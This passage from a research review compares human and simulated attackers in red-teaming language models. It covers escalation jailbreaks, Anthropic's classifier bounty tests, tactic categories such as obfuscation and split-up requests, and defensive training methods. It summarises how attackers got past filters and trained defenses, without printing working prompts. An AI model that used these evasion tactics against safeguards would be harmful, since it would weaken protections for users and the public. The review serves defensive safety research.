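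### What more time or more people would achieve

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the share of assignments that succeed within k attempts should be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With the per-attempt rates and average numbers of attempts in the table, this formula predicts about 39% for GPT-5-Mini, 19% for the trained model and 8% for the monitored system. The actual shares were 36.2%, 11.7% and 7.1%.

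Rounding could explain the small difference for the monitored system. A rate printed as 0.002 could lie between 0.0015 and 0.0025, which gives predictions from 6% to 10%. Rounding can't explain the result for the trained model, where even a rate of 0.0035 would give a prediction of 17%.

The formula probably overshoots because the odds differed between tasks and between workers, and the number of attempts also varied. A few very long sessions raise the average number of attempts without adding as many successful assignments as the formula predicts.

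The published rates suggest this unevenness. At 0.004 successes per attempt and 52 attempts, an average assignment would contain about 0.21 successful attempts, but only 0.117 of assignments succeeded. Either some workers succeeded several times in the same assignment, or Guo and colleagues averaged the rates of individual assignments, which gives extra weight to quick successes. They don't say how they calculated the figure. Dividing the share of successful assignments by the average number of attempts gives lower rates of about 0.011 for GPT-5-Mini and 0.0022 for the trained model.

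These estimates assume that the odds of success stay constant across attempts. At the published rates, a worker would need about 46 attempts for an even chance of succeeding against GPT-5-Mini and about 173 against the trained model. At the lower rates, the worker would need about 63 and 310. The training therefore means an attacker needs roughly four or five times as many attempts, which would discourage a casual user more than a determined one.

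Guo and colleagues also tested whether an attacker improves with practice. They removed the safety guardrails from a version of GPT-5 and trained it by reinforcement learning to attack the trained defender, which was held fixed. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed gradually on all three groups of tasks in which it had to cause a rule violation. The defender had learned to resist the original attacker but still had weaknesses that another attacker could learn to exploit.

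Adding the output monitor slowed this attacker considerably. On fixed tests, extra safeguards had made the trained model less capable while adding little to its robustness and sometimes reducing it. A developer who relied on those tests might have discarded a safeguard that helps against attackers who adapt.

The effect of adding more people depends on how the successes were distributed across task types, which Guo and colleagues don't report. About 14 workers attacked the trained model on each task type, with 31 successes in total. If every worker had the same independent 11.7% chance of success, at least one of 14 would succeed on a given task about 82% of the time, so a small crowd could achieve most goals. But if all 31 successes came from two or three easy task types, even a large crowd might fail at the others.

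### How far these tasks are from escalation

Guo and colleagues don't say whether the workers could hold a conversation of several turns. They write that the workers refined their attacks iteratively, but every example task in the paper has a slot for just one message. Wallace and colleagues, who used the same tasks in developing GPT-Red, also describe them as conversations with a single empty slot. Most likely, each attempt was a new message in the same slot, so workers could adapt between attempts but couldn't build up to a request within a conversation.

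The tasks also make the danger easy to recognize. When the attacker's message arrives, a model with a secret PIN already has instructions not to reveal it. In an escalation attack, the model has no instruction specifying which answer to withhold.

Two other results from the paper come closer to escalation. The first is from multi-turn conversations that people wrote while attacking earlier OpenAI models, in which instructions from different sources conflict. Training raised the share that the model handled correctly from 84% to 95% for conflicts between system and user, and from 83% to 95% for conflicts between developer and user. The share for conflicts between system and developer stayed at 86%. Because these attacks were recorded earlier, the people who wrote them were not adapting to the trained model.

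Guo and colleagues also tested the model on conversations about harmful subjects such as harassment and illegal activity, with a written safety policy in the system message. Unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, while helpfulness stayed about the same. Training on PINs and banned words thus helped the model follow rules about much more serious matters when the system message stated those rules. However, the set of conversations was fixed, and no attacker adapted them.

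### Filters that people attacked for thousands of hours

Anthropic has had people try to obtain dangerous information directly, and for much longer, but it was testing a different kind of defense. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that monitor a conversation and can block it regardless of how the main model would have answered.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which one classifier reads the user's input and another reads the reply while the model is still writing it. The training data starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model writes requests and answers for every category on the list, and programs then translate, paraphrase and disguise them. Another model uses descriptions of known jailbreaks to add attacks, some of them multi-turn. Part of the training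 data therefore came from simulated attackers, but escalation was only one of many tactics in it.

Three large tests with people followed. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same name as the paper, covers the second. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the third and introduces a successor that needs less compute. In the table, a universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions in the test.

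| Test | People | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active | 4,720 | None | About 44% |
| Public demo, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 | One | Not reported |
| Successor, production version | Not reported | 1,736 | None | 0.05% |

For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bounty program and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A single report could earn up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, based on usage logs and their own accounts. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000". None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards.

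That standard is much stricter than the one in most jailbreak research. Sharma and colleagues chose it because a novice who wants to build a weapon needs reliable answers at nearly every step. But at the same half-detail threshold, four reports showed successful attacks on even the most resistant question, and more than 30 did on the least resistant. People therefore succeeded on all ten questions by the measure that Li and colleagues used in 2024, which is the share of goals that at least one person achieved.

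That count overstates the danger. In many high-scoring reports, the attackers had reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, or had drawn out very long answers that happened to match the scoring list. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

The participants tried gradual escalation along with role-play, encodings and other tactics, but the paper gives no separate success rate for escalation. Little of the protection came from the main model. When Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system, the attack succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The thousands of hours of attempts are therefore good evidence about filters but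 provide very little evidence about whether a model's own training stops people.

The first test also shows less than it could because the prototype refused 44% of ordinary conversations, which made it too cautious to release. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, but the bounty participants never attacked that version.

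In the public demo, which covered only chemical weapons, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions during the first five days. Four people did on the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with an attack that Anthropic considered borderline. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker wouldn't know. On the other hand, a test that ended after five days would have missed all four successes.

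Cunningham and colleagues later found that attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. They replaced the two separate filters with one that checks each reply together with its input. In the production version, a probe that uses little compute first checks the main model's activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a full classifier.

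Training the probe raised a problem that also applies to escalation. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful exchange may begin innocently. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for calling that innocent beginning harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position t by

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the probe's smoothed harm score at that position, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless and still learn to react when the exchange turns harmful. In an exchange labeled harmless, a high score anywhere gets a heavy penalty, which keeps false alarms down.

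Participants found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the production version. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail. The rate is the lowest in the paper, but a single event is weak evidence. The previous generation had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

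Such results depend heavily on who is attacking. No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version in 569,000 attempts. Experts outside the program found one, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. Likewise, in the prompt-injection competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people as a group eventually succeeded in every scenario.

### The missing test

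Searches of research papers turned up no study that tests the same model against adaptive human attackers with and without defensive training on escalation data. A company's system card or a government institute's report may contain one.

Recent papers still test with simulated attackers. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (October 2026), a security team tested two models with about 15,000 attack prompts. For the escalation attacks, one language model wrote each new message, for up to 20 turns, and another decided whether the attack had succeeded.

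The missing test would need at least three versions of one model: one with no additional safety training, one trained on simulated escalation, and one given the same amount of training on single-message attacks. The third version would show whether the escalation data matters or any extra safety training would do as well. All three should run with the same system prompt, because Ma and colleagues found that instructions alone made one of their models considerably safer. They should also run without external filters.

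The organizers would randomly assign people to versions of the model and give them harmful goals that were absent from the training data. People could write as many turns as they liked, start over and change tactics. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers about any defense they face. The organizers could explain escalation training to everyone without revealing who was attacking which version, so the groups would have the same knowledge and expectations.

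The time limit should be the same for everyone and long enough for people to learn from failed attempts. Researchers should report the time to each success as well as the final success rate. A model that withstands attacks for three hours instead of ten minutes has improved, but the February 2025 demo shows how delay can look like resistance in a short test. Researchers should also report how many people succeeded on each goal, which the IH-Challenge results omit, because that number shows what a larger group could achieve.

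Human reviewers who don't know which version produced an answer should check the successes. Anthropic's bounty program showed that people paid to satisfy an automatic grader will find ways to do so without obtaining much dangerous information. A separate set of harmless requests should measure over-refusal on all three versions.

Researchers should then run simulated attackers against the same versions of the model, with the same goals. These should include the attackers used in training and at least one that was not. If training prevents 90% of successful attacks by simulated attackers but only 40% of those by people, the protection carries over only in part. Researchers could also replay each successful human conversation, unchanged, against the other versions to measure how much recorded human attacks underestimate the danger from a person who adapts.

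A large developer has ample resources to run such a test. Suppose that people succeed on 60% of goals against the ordinary model. Researchers would need about 385 sessions per version, each with one person pursuing one goal, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. At half an hour per session, testing three versions would take about 580 hours. Sessions that share a person or a goal aren't independent, so the test might need twice as many hours, which is still less than the 1,736 hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's production filter.

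## What human attackers do that simulated attackers do not

Without that test, researchers have to look for the causes of the gap in how people attack. Studies of human red-teamers describe three traits that could matter. People adapt to a model's replies, persist after failures, and exploit the quirks of the model they are attacking. Some simulated attackers share these traits, at least in part.

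### The tactics people used in 2024

Much of the evidence comes from the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues. Their red-teamers labeled each successful attack with its main tactic, chosen from seven categories developed over dozens of commercial red-teaming projects.

| Tactic | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks openly for the harmful content |
| Echoing | Asks the model to repeat, confirm or expand on a harmful statement |
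| Hidden-intention streamlining | Asks for things that look harmless separately but add up to a harmful request |
| Injection | Supplies a specific input meant to produce a particular output |
| Obfuscation | Buries the harmful content in harmless text, symbols or synonyms |
| Output format | Asks for the answer in a particular style or format |
| Request framing | Presents the request in a context that makes help seem more acceptable |

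Only hidden-intention streamlining inherently requires several turns, and it is the closest of the seven tactics to a simulated escalation attack. It was effective against every defense, but so were obfuscation and direct requests. Training a model only on escalation may therefore give it little exposure to many of the tactics people use.

The red-teamers labeled only their successes, so the labels don't show each tactic's success rate. A tactic might account for many successes because people tried it most. Each attack also got only one label, even if it combined several tactics.

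Li and colleagues also invited the red-teamers to comment on each defense's strengths and weaknesses. Answering was optional, and each question about the four HarmBench defenses drew only three to six published comments. Because the defenses date from 2024, the comments are better evidence of how people learn than of current models' weaknesses.

Some comments also conflict with the study's other data. One respondent called direct requests nearly unusable against RR, but they were among the tactics that worked on every defense. Another recalled that successful attacks on CYGNET took 10 to 15 minutes longer, apparently compared with DERTA, but the group's average times for the two defenses differ by only about four minutes.

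### Adapting to replies

An attacker adapts if a different reply from the model would have led to a different next message.

Li and colleagues found that 91.6% of successful attacks on HarmBench goals took more than one turn, as did 85.7% of those on the biosecurity questions. The attackers made use of the conversation, but they could have written all their messages in advance. The published dataset leaves out the models' replies, so other researchers can't easily tell which messages the attackers wrote in reaction to them.

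The survey gives more direct evidence. One red-teamer built attacks on CYGNET from information the model had provided earlier in the conversation. Another said they worked more slowly and carefully against RR because one bad turn could end the attempt.

In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, many of them as a hobby (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). Attackers most often worked out their approach during the attack, relying on intuition and on what they had learned from earlier attempts. The researchers looked for people who were active in online discussions and chose to study manual attacks, so their findings describe enthusiasts. Interviews also can't establish whether adapting made the attacks more likely to succeed.

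Records of people's behavior fit this account. In the Crucible data, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* found irregular gaps between messages in manual sessions, while automated sessions ran at a steady pace. The paper attributes the longer gaps to users studying the model's replies. That is plausible, but the logs record only when messages arrived, and users might equally have been doing something unrelated.

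Simulated attackers range from Red Queen's fixed scripts to X-Teaming and GPT-Red, which revise their messages based on the target's responses.

The search program that Nasr and colleagues built for their prompt-injection tests also adapts. It stores earlier attempts with the target's output and a score from 1 to 10. A language model then reads a selection of them and proposes eight new candidates. To maintain variety, the program keeps the best attempts of different lengths and kinds instead of only the best overall.

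Simulated attackers can adapt too, but developers lose that adaptation when they train a model on attacks generated in advance, as Ma and colleagues did. Even if the attacker originally reacted to a target's replies, its messages are now fixed and don't respond to the model being trained.

### Persisting

Persistence means continuing after a failure, in the same conversation, in a new one or on another day. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, average times to success ranged from 12.6 to 17.3 minutes. These averages understate how persistent people were because they exclude failed attempts and because the 30-minute limit kept them low.

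The biosecurity test, which had no such limit, gives a better idea of how much failure people put up with. Successful attacks took 20.5 minutes on average, but the red-teamers spent 240 hours on the test. Even if they had succeeded on all 43 questions, that would account for less than 15 hours. Most of the remaining time presumably went into failed attempts.

Other groups of attackers were persistent too. Most of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. One described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. In *IH-Challenge*, paid workers averaged 52 attempts per assignment against the hardened model.

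*Render Before Reading* (2026), a more recent example, studied a defense against prompt injection. Seven expert red-teamers spent 144 hours on it, at a cost of about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 attack strategies. Of these, 386 (about 13%) worked against at least one model, which is roughly one for every 22 minutes of effort.

The Crucible records show what such persistence can achieve. According to *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, yet users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. They made about 32 attempts per challenge on average. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the share solved would be

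1 − (1 − 0.0197)^32 ≈ 47%.

The calculation is rough because the challenges varied in difficulty and a few users made thousands of attempts, but it shows that repetition alone could produce a solve rate close to the real one. The totals therefore don't prove that users learned from their failures, even if many did.

Some people kept trying for months. One challenge, brig1, drew 55,201 attempts, of which about 0.03% succeeded. *AIRTBench* (2025), which tests how well language models solve AI security challenges on their own, reports that people took an average of 2,440 hours to solve brig1. That is over three months, so it must include long breaks. None of the models tested solved it, although they solved many other challenges in minutes. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones might do better.

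Test organizers can also encourage persistence. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, shorter successful attacks scored higher, so participants had a reason to continue even after succeeding. People with other motives might give up sooner or try much harder.

How a person persists depends partly on the defense. In the survey by Li and colleagues, red-teamers reported that one refusal from LAT, or one lapse into nonsense from RR, often ruined the rest of the conversation, so they had to start again or return to an earlier point. They found DERTA easier to make helpful again after a refusal, and one respondent succeeded by explaining the same thing several times. A defense that forces a restart takes more of the attacker's time, but it also removes the evidence of earlier attempts from the conversation.

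Programs can easily make more attempts than people, so people have no advantage in number of attempts. Whether later attempts improve on earlier ones matters more. Nasr and colleagues' search program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 permitted queries. When they looked quickly through its attacks, they noticed no completely new strategies.

Training can improve this. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent in a test environment. Both could choose which task to work on next and carry lessons from one attempt to another. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress.

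The simulated attackers that produce escalation data tend to be less persistent than human attackers. Most work within a fixed number of turns or plans and then move on to the next goal.

### Exploiting one model's quirks

A quirk here is a weakness that one model has and most others don't. An attacker exploits it by working out what is unusual about the target and choosing an attack to match.

Red-teamers described this kind of learning in their comments on RR in Li and colleagues' survey. Several concluded that particular words made the model produce nonsense, so they avoided those words. One also noticed that the defense reacted more to the model's own answers than to the user's questions, which is plausible because RR's training targets harmful answers. Another used some conversations only to find out what triggered the defense, then attacked in later ones.

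What people learned about one defense didn't always help with the next. One respondent relied on a tactic against CYGNET that almost never worked on LAT, and eventually found another that did. However, a second respondent had a lot of success against LAT with an idea closely related to the first tactic. The defenses may really differ, or the first respondent may just have used a version of the tactic that didn't suit LAT.

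Other respondents adapted less, and one used much the same tactics against LAT as against other models. Some beliefs about a defense may also have been wrong. One respondent, suspecting that LAT remembered deleted attempts, took precautions without knowing whether they made any difference. The survey shows that some red-teamers tailored their attacks to a defense, but it does not establish that this tailoring explains their success.

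The people Inie and colleagues interviewed described successful prompts as fragile. A prompt could stop working after an update or fail on another company's model, and some attackers' methods stopped working from week to week. Specific techniques became outdated faster than the broader strategies behind them. People may therefore be able to break a newer model by applying old strategies in new ways, even if recorded attacks no longer work on it.

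A public competition in March and April 2025 provides data on how well human attacks on one model work on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times. The models acted as agents that could use simulated tools to carry out tasks. Participants could chat with them directly or plant text in material the models would read. The organizers hid the models' names but gave immediate feedback, so participants had to learn about each model mostly from its behavior.

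The organizers later tried attacks that had succeeded against one model on the others. The attacks did best on the models they had originally beaten, and the paper describes most of them as highly tailored to one model and one scenario. Selection could explain part of this pattern, because the attacks were chosen for having worked on their original models. They would tend to do better there even if the attackers had not tailored them to those models.

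Many attacks worked on more than one model. Those that had beaten robust models tended to transfer well to weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses, so someone who has learned to attack one model may find its successor easier to attack. One reusable template, which needed only a new harmful request for each scenario, succeeded on 33% to 58% of scenarios across five models. Human attackers evidently look for general weaknesses as well as those specific to one model, and such a template could spread quickly to attackers with no special skill.

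In the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants found no successful attack for some combinations of model and scenario. This unevenness fits the idea that each model has its own weak points, but it could also mean that some models were more robust or that fewer people tried those combinations.

Whether simulated attackers exploit quirks depends on how researchers build them. A fixed script can't, because it treats every model alike. An attacker trained against a single target may learn that target's weaknesses and little else. Wallace and colleagues found that when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker improved mainly against that defender, did worse against others, and was more likely to settle on a few strategies. Such an attacker exploits a quirk but hasn't learned how to find new ones, whereas a human red-teamer can look for a new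 weakness within half an hour.

GPT-Red comes closer to what people do, because training against many defenders taught it to look for each one's weaknesses. It also attacked a real system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. Wallace and colleagues gave it a description of the system and a simulation to practice on, and it achieved all three of its goals, including a price cut and the cancellation of another customer's order.

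This evidence comes from prompt injection and may not carry over to simulated escalation. The attackers behind the three public training sets had at most three target models each. If none of those targets had a certain weakness, the attackers could not discover it. A model trained on the resulting conversations might still have that weakness, and a person could find it.

### Which trait makes the difference

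No published experiment appears to have measured how much each trait contributes to human attackers' success. The three traits occur together in ordinary red-teaming, because someone who persists sees more replies and so learns more about the model's quirks. Researchers could separate their effects by hiding the replies from some red-teamers, limiting others to a few attempts, and moving a third group to a different model after every attempt.

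Experiments with automated attackers have separated the effect of adapting an attack from the effect of trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues compared revised attempts with independent ones, using the same number of queries for each.

Nasr and colleagues ran a similar comparison, varying what the attacker knew about a defense. They attacked MELON, which runs a model a second time on a different task to check for planted instructions. Their search program succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing how MELON worked, and in 95% with full knowledge. The program was given this knowledge, whereas a person would usually have to discover it. Both experiments concerned conflicting or planted instructions, and neither tested people.

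Human and simulated attackers also tend to receive different instructions, which further complicates the comparison. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that researchers' instructions for people tended to be long, concern a specific field and draw on the participants' expertise. Instructions for AI agents more often targeted harm in general, and some merely told the agent to play an expert. A simulated attacker might look less resourceful than a person partly because its instructions were vaguer.

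Subject expertise may matter as much as any of the three traits. The red-teamers in the biosecurity test were experienced at attacking models but had no technical background in biosecurity, and they struggled to succeed within 30 minutes. Li and colleagues suspect that extracting highly technical knowledge requires knowing the field. If so, tests with general red-teamers could underestimate what a specialist would achieve.

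People also use language models to help them attack. One of the CYGNET red-teamers had another chatbot write material for the attack. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* counted 347 cases in the Crucible data in which a user automated at least some of the work on a challenge. In 187 of them, the user also attacked by hand.

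## Which training data could narrow the gap, and what it costs

Human attackers adapt, persist and exploit quirks based on how a particular model replies, so no fixed set of conversations can fully capture what they do. Developers can still approximate human attacks better than a scripted simulated attacker does by training on conversations that people wrote, using a language model to generate more attacks from tactics people invented, or continually training an automated attacker alongside the defender. All three approaches also need harmless conversations that resemble attacks, because a model trained without them tends to refuse too much.

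### Conversations that people wrote

Conversations with human attackers show the wording and tactics people actually use, and sometimes how they changed direction after a refusal. But few sets of these multi-turn conversations exist. Researchers use the 537 conversations that Li and colleagues published mostly for testing, so a developer who trained on them would need a new test.

Two recent projects give a rough idea of what human-written attacks cost. In *Render Before Reading*, seven experts produced 386 working attack strategies for about $20,000, or about $52 each. The $40,000 in prizes at Gray Swan AI's late-2025 competition works out to less than $5 per successful attempt, but that figure excludes the organizers' costs and counts close variants of an attack separately. At $52 per attack, collecting one successful human attack for each conversation in XGuard-Train would cost about $1.6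 million. Both projects collected prompt injections rather than escalating conversations, which probably take longer to write.

In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) used some of the existing human data to train guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe and leave the chatbot unchanged. The training set had only 779 conversations, 385 of them attacks, each with at least eight user messages. Some of the attacks were red-team attempts that Anthropic collected from people, and the rest came from the dataset behind *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*.

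Kim kept only the user's messages and turned them into a list, so that a whole conversation became one short text. This suits human recordings, which may lack the model's replies. It also makes training much cheaper. Suppose a conversation has n turns, with U word fragments in each user message and R in each reply. Training a guard model on the conversation as it stands after every turn takes

n(n + 1)/2 × (U + R)

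word fragments, whereas the list takes about nU. Including the cost of generating replies, Kim calculated 15.7 million for full conversations and 169,000 for the lists. Part of the saving comes from training on each conversation only once, in its complete form, which gives the guard model no practice at spotting an attack halfway through. The lists also hide how the attacker adapted, because nobody can tell what a message was reacting to without the reply before it.

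Kim tested three list formats on three guard models using SafeDialBench, a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks. Only one of the nine combinations caught more attacks than the same guard model trained on full conversations. Qwen3Guard caught 93.8% with a bulleted list, compared with 54.9% with full conversations. Llama Guard dropped from 75.1% with full conversations to between 17% and 25% with lists. The Qwen3Guard gain is doubtful, because its full-conversation version scored exactly 54.9% in all three training runs, while every other configuration varied from run to run. The scores also don't count false alarms, so a guard model that flagged every conversation would score 100%.

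Llama Guard missed about three quarters of SafeDialBench but did much better on human attacks. Kim tested it on 102 attacks from the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks set and 93 harmless conversations. It caught 100 of the attacks and wrongly flagged one or two of the harmless conversations, depending on the format. The human attempts in its training data may be the reason, but Kim reports only one training run for this test and gives no score for Llama Guard before training or for a version trained without those attempts. The test also measured how well a filter catches recorded attacks, so it doesn't show whether human data would make a chatbot itself more resistant to people who adapt.

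People can also label attacks instead of writing them. For *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, human annotators read 2,177 simulated attacks and marked which turns showed harmful intent and how severe it was. They knew the attacker's goal from the start, information a model doesn't have when talking to a stranger. A language model then wrote reasons for their labels, and the researchers trained a small moderator model on the labels and reasons. The moderator adds a warning to the user's message when it detects a possible attack.

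With GPT-4.1 as the chatbot, the moderator cut Crescendo's success rate from 88% to 18% and ActorAttack's from 62% to 14%. It cut the success rate of X-Teaming, the strongest of the three attacks, only from 100% to 90%. ActorAttack was one of the methods used to generate the training conversations. Careful human labeling therefore didn't make up for a narrow range of simulated attackers, at least against X-Teaming.

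### Human tactics multiplied by a model

A cheaper approach is to collect the tactics people use in attacks and have a language model apply them to new requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the best-known example, extracted jailbreak tactics partly by hand and partly with GPT-4, then built a training set called WildJailbreak. According to Kim's summary, the tactics came from real conversations between users and chatbots and formed about 5,700 clusters. This method can supply the variety of tactics that many people find by trial and error, but not the process of finding them.

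Wu, Mao and colleagues (*TRIDENT*, 2025) compared this kind of data with several alternatives. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples from each source and tested each resulting model on single-message harmful requests. Their dataset, TRIDENT-Edge, was fully synthetic. A language model invented characters with criminal motives, wrote requests in their voices and disguised the requests with six known jailbreak methods.

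The table gives attack success rates on three of the tests, leaving out those that the researchers built themselves or modified with tactics from their own training data.

| Training data | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | SC-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 19% | 25% | 35% |
| Crowdworkers' attacks | 7% | 23% | 28% |
| Harmful requests from real ChatGPT users | 7% | 20% | 11% |
| WildTeaming data | 9% | 7% | 6% |
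| TRIDENT-Edge | 2% | 9% | 8% |

The crowdworkers' attacks helped least on two of the three tests, although people wrote them to break a model. One possible reason is that they date from 2022 and contain few tricks. Wu and colleagues classified the tactics in each dataset, and the ten most common tactics were all rarer in the crowdworkers' attacks than in the WildTeaming data. Having people write the attacks evidently isn't enough if those people are inexperienced attackers.

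But the replies may matter as much as the requests. The WildTeaming data and the real users' requests came without replies, so Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write careful, safe ones. They apparently kept the replies that came with the crowdworkers' set. Comparing the WildTeaming data with the real users' requests avoids this difference, because both got their replies in the same way. The WildTeaming data did better on StrongREJECT and SC-Safety and slightly worse on HarmBench, so multiplying human tactics seems to add something that raw user requests lack.

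Rapid-response training starts from much less material. A developer notices a few new attacks, has a language model write many variants of them, and trains on the variants before the attacks spread. This can be fast and cheap, but its value depends on whether it also protects against attacks the developer hasn't seen.

In *TRIDENT*, Wu and colleagues disguised the same harmful requests with either one rewriting method or a mixture of six, then trained on each set. Training on the single method cut the success rate of attacks that used it from 41% to 12%. The success rate of role-play attacks went from 44% to 49%, so the protection didn't transfer to them. Training on the mixture brought the two rates down to 3% and 9%, but the mixture contained both tactics, so this result doesn't test transfer to new ones.

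The same experiment included DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people had circulated online. Training on the single method lowered the attack success rate on DAN from 49% to 30%, and training on the mixture lowered it to 20%. People wrote these prompts, so training on variants of known tactics does help against some human attacks. But each prompt is a single message that nobody revised after a refusal. A developer who trains on variants of one observed attack shouldn't expect them to protect against a different tactic, which a person is likely to try next.

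### Attackers that change with the defender

An attacker that keeps learning can add some adaptation and persistence to the training data, because it has to find attacks that still work against the defender's latest replies. It can also discover that defender's quirks, including those the training creates.

*MTSA* trains on whole conversations. An attacking model and a defending model talk for up to five turns, then both train on the results, and this process runs for three rounds. To judge a reply in the middle of a conversation, the researchers generate two alternatives, continue the conversation from each to its end, and score the endings. The defender learns to prefer the reply that leads to the better ending, which can teach it to avoid harmless-looking answers that an attacker would later exploit.

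On Zephyr, a small open model, the success rate of MTSA's own attacker fell from 74.5% to 42.5% after one round of training and 23.5% after three. ActorAttack's rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5% and Red Queen's from 57.5% to 19.5%, although neither was used in the training. The relative drop was about the same for all three attackers. However, MTSA's attacker started with a few strategies written by the researchers, who acknowledge that its attacks can't go beyond what those strategies cover. Their experiments also don't show how much of the gain came from updating the attacker between rounds.

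The computation is modest. Compared with training only on the last turn, the method raised the number of word fragments from 1,792 to 2,158, or about 20%. (The paper gives 17%, which is the difference divided by the larger number.)

Yan and colleagues also trained their defense, MUSE-D, on risky intermediate turns, but they gathered the attacks only once. Their attack program explores a conversation as a tree, trying many continuations from each point. They count a turn as risky if the share of its continuations that end in a successful attack exceeds a threshold.

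On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary preference optimization reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 57.0% to 38.5%, while MUSE-D reduced it to 14.5%. MUSE-D's advantage was much smaller against Yan and colleagues' own attack, which succeeded on 78.5% of goals before training, 54.5% after ordinary training and 47.5% after MUSE-D. On Llama-3-8B, MUSE-D cut that same attack's success rate from 36.0% to 1.5%. All the training conversations came from attacks on Llama-3-8B, so the weaker result on Qwen may reflect how specific the data was to that model.

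When He and colleagues later tested MUSE-D on Qwen2.5-7B, its protection transferred less between attackers. It cut the success rate by 88% for Yan and colleagues' attack, 35% for ActorAttack, and 42% for He and colleagues' own trained attacker. Their results also support the idea that middle turns matter. When they deleted one earlier exchange from a successful attack and had the model answer the final message again, the answer became safe in 47.1% of cases. Some of those changes could be due to chance, because the model wrote a new answer each time.

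Their own defense, however, gained little from training on the risky middle turns. Including them lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 17.6% to 15.7% of goals, and the rates for the other two attacks changed by less than a percentage point. The percentages are consistent with a list of 159 goals, which would make the largest difference three goals. It is unclear how much early intervention helps once a model has learned to refuse at the end of a conversation.

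Online self-play could narrow the gap most, because attacker and defender learn at the same time. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used one small model for both roles, which kept the cost far below that of GPT-Red.

The model first plays the attacker and rewrites a seed request, which is either harmful or harmless but similar in form to a harmful one. It should disguise a harmful seed while keeping the intent, and make a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The model then plays the defender and answers the rewritten request. In both roles it can reason before it writes, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.

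A classifier then decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender's reward has two parts, worth a for avoiding harm and b for refusing at the right time. The attacker gets the opposite of the defender's score.

| Request | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | a + b |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | a − b |
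| Harmful | Harmful help | −a − b |
| Harmless | Harmless help | a + b |
| Harmless | Refusal | a − b |

Two smaller rewards enforce the game's rules. Both roles earn points for keeping their reasoning separate from their answers. The attacker also gains points if its rewritten request is the same type as the seed, harmful or harmless, and loses the same number if it isn't. Without that rule, the attacker could turn every seed into the same type of request.

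Training then makes the better-scoring texts more likely. For the word fragment at position t, the model's credit is

A_t = R − β Σ_(i≥t) log[π(y_i)/π₀(y_i)],

where R is the total reward for that role, π is the model's probability for each fragment given the text before it, π₀ is that of a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from the copy. Liu and colleagues subtract the average credit for the role and divide by its standard deviation. They do this separately for attacker and defender, since one model has to learn from opposite rewards. The update raises the probability of fragments with above-average credit, with a cap on how far it can move at once. An optional second objective trains the model on ordinary answers it wrote earlier, because the game alone can make it worse at open-ended conversation.

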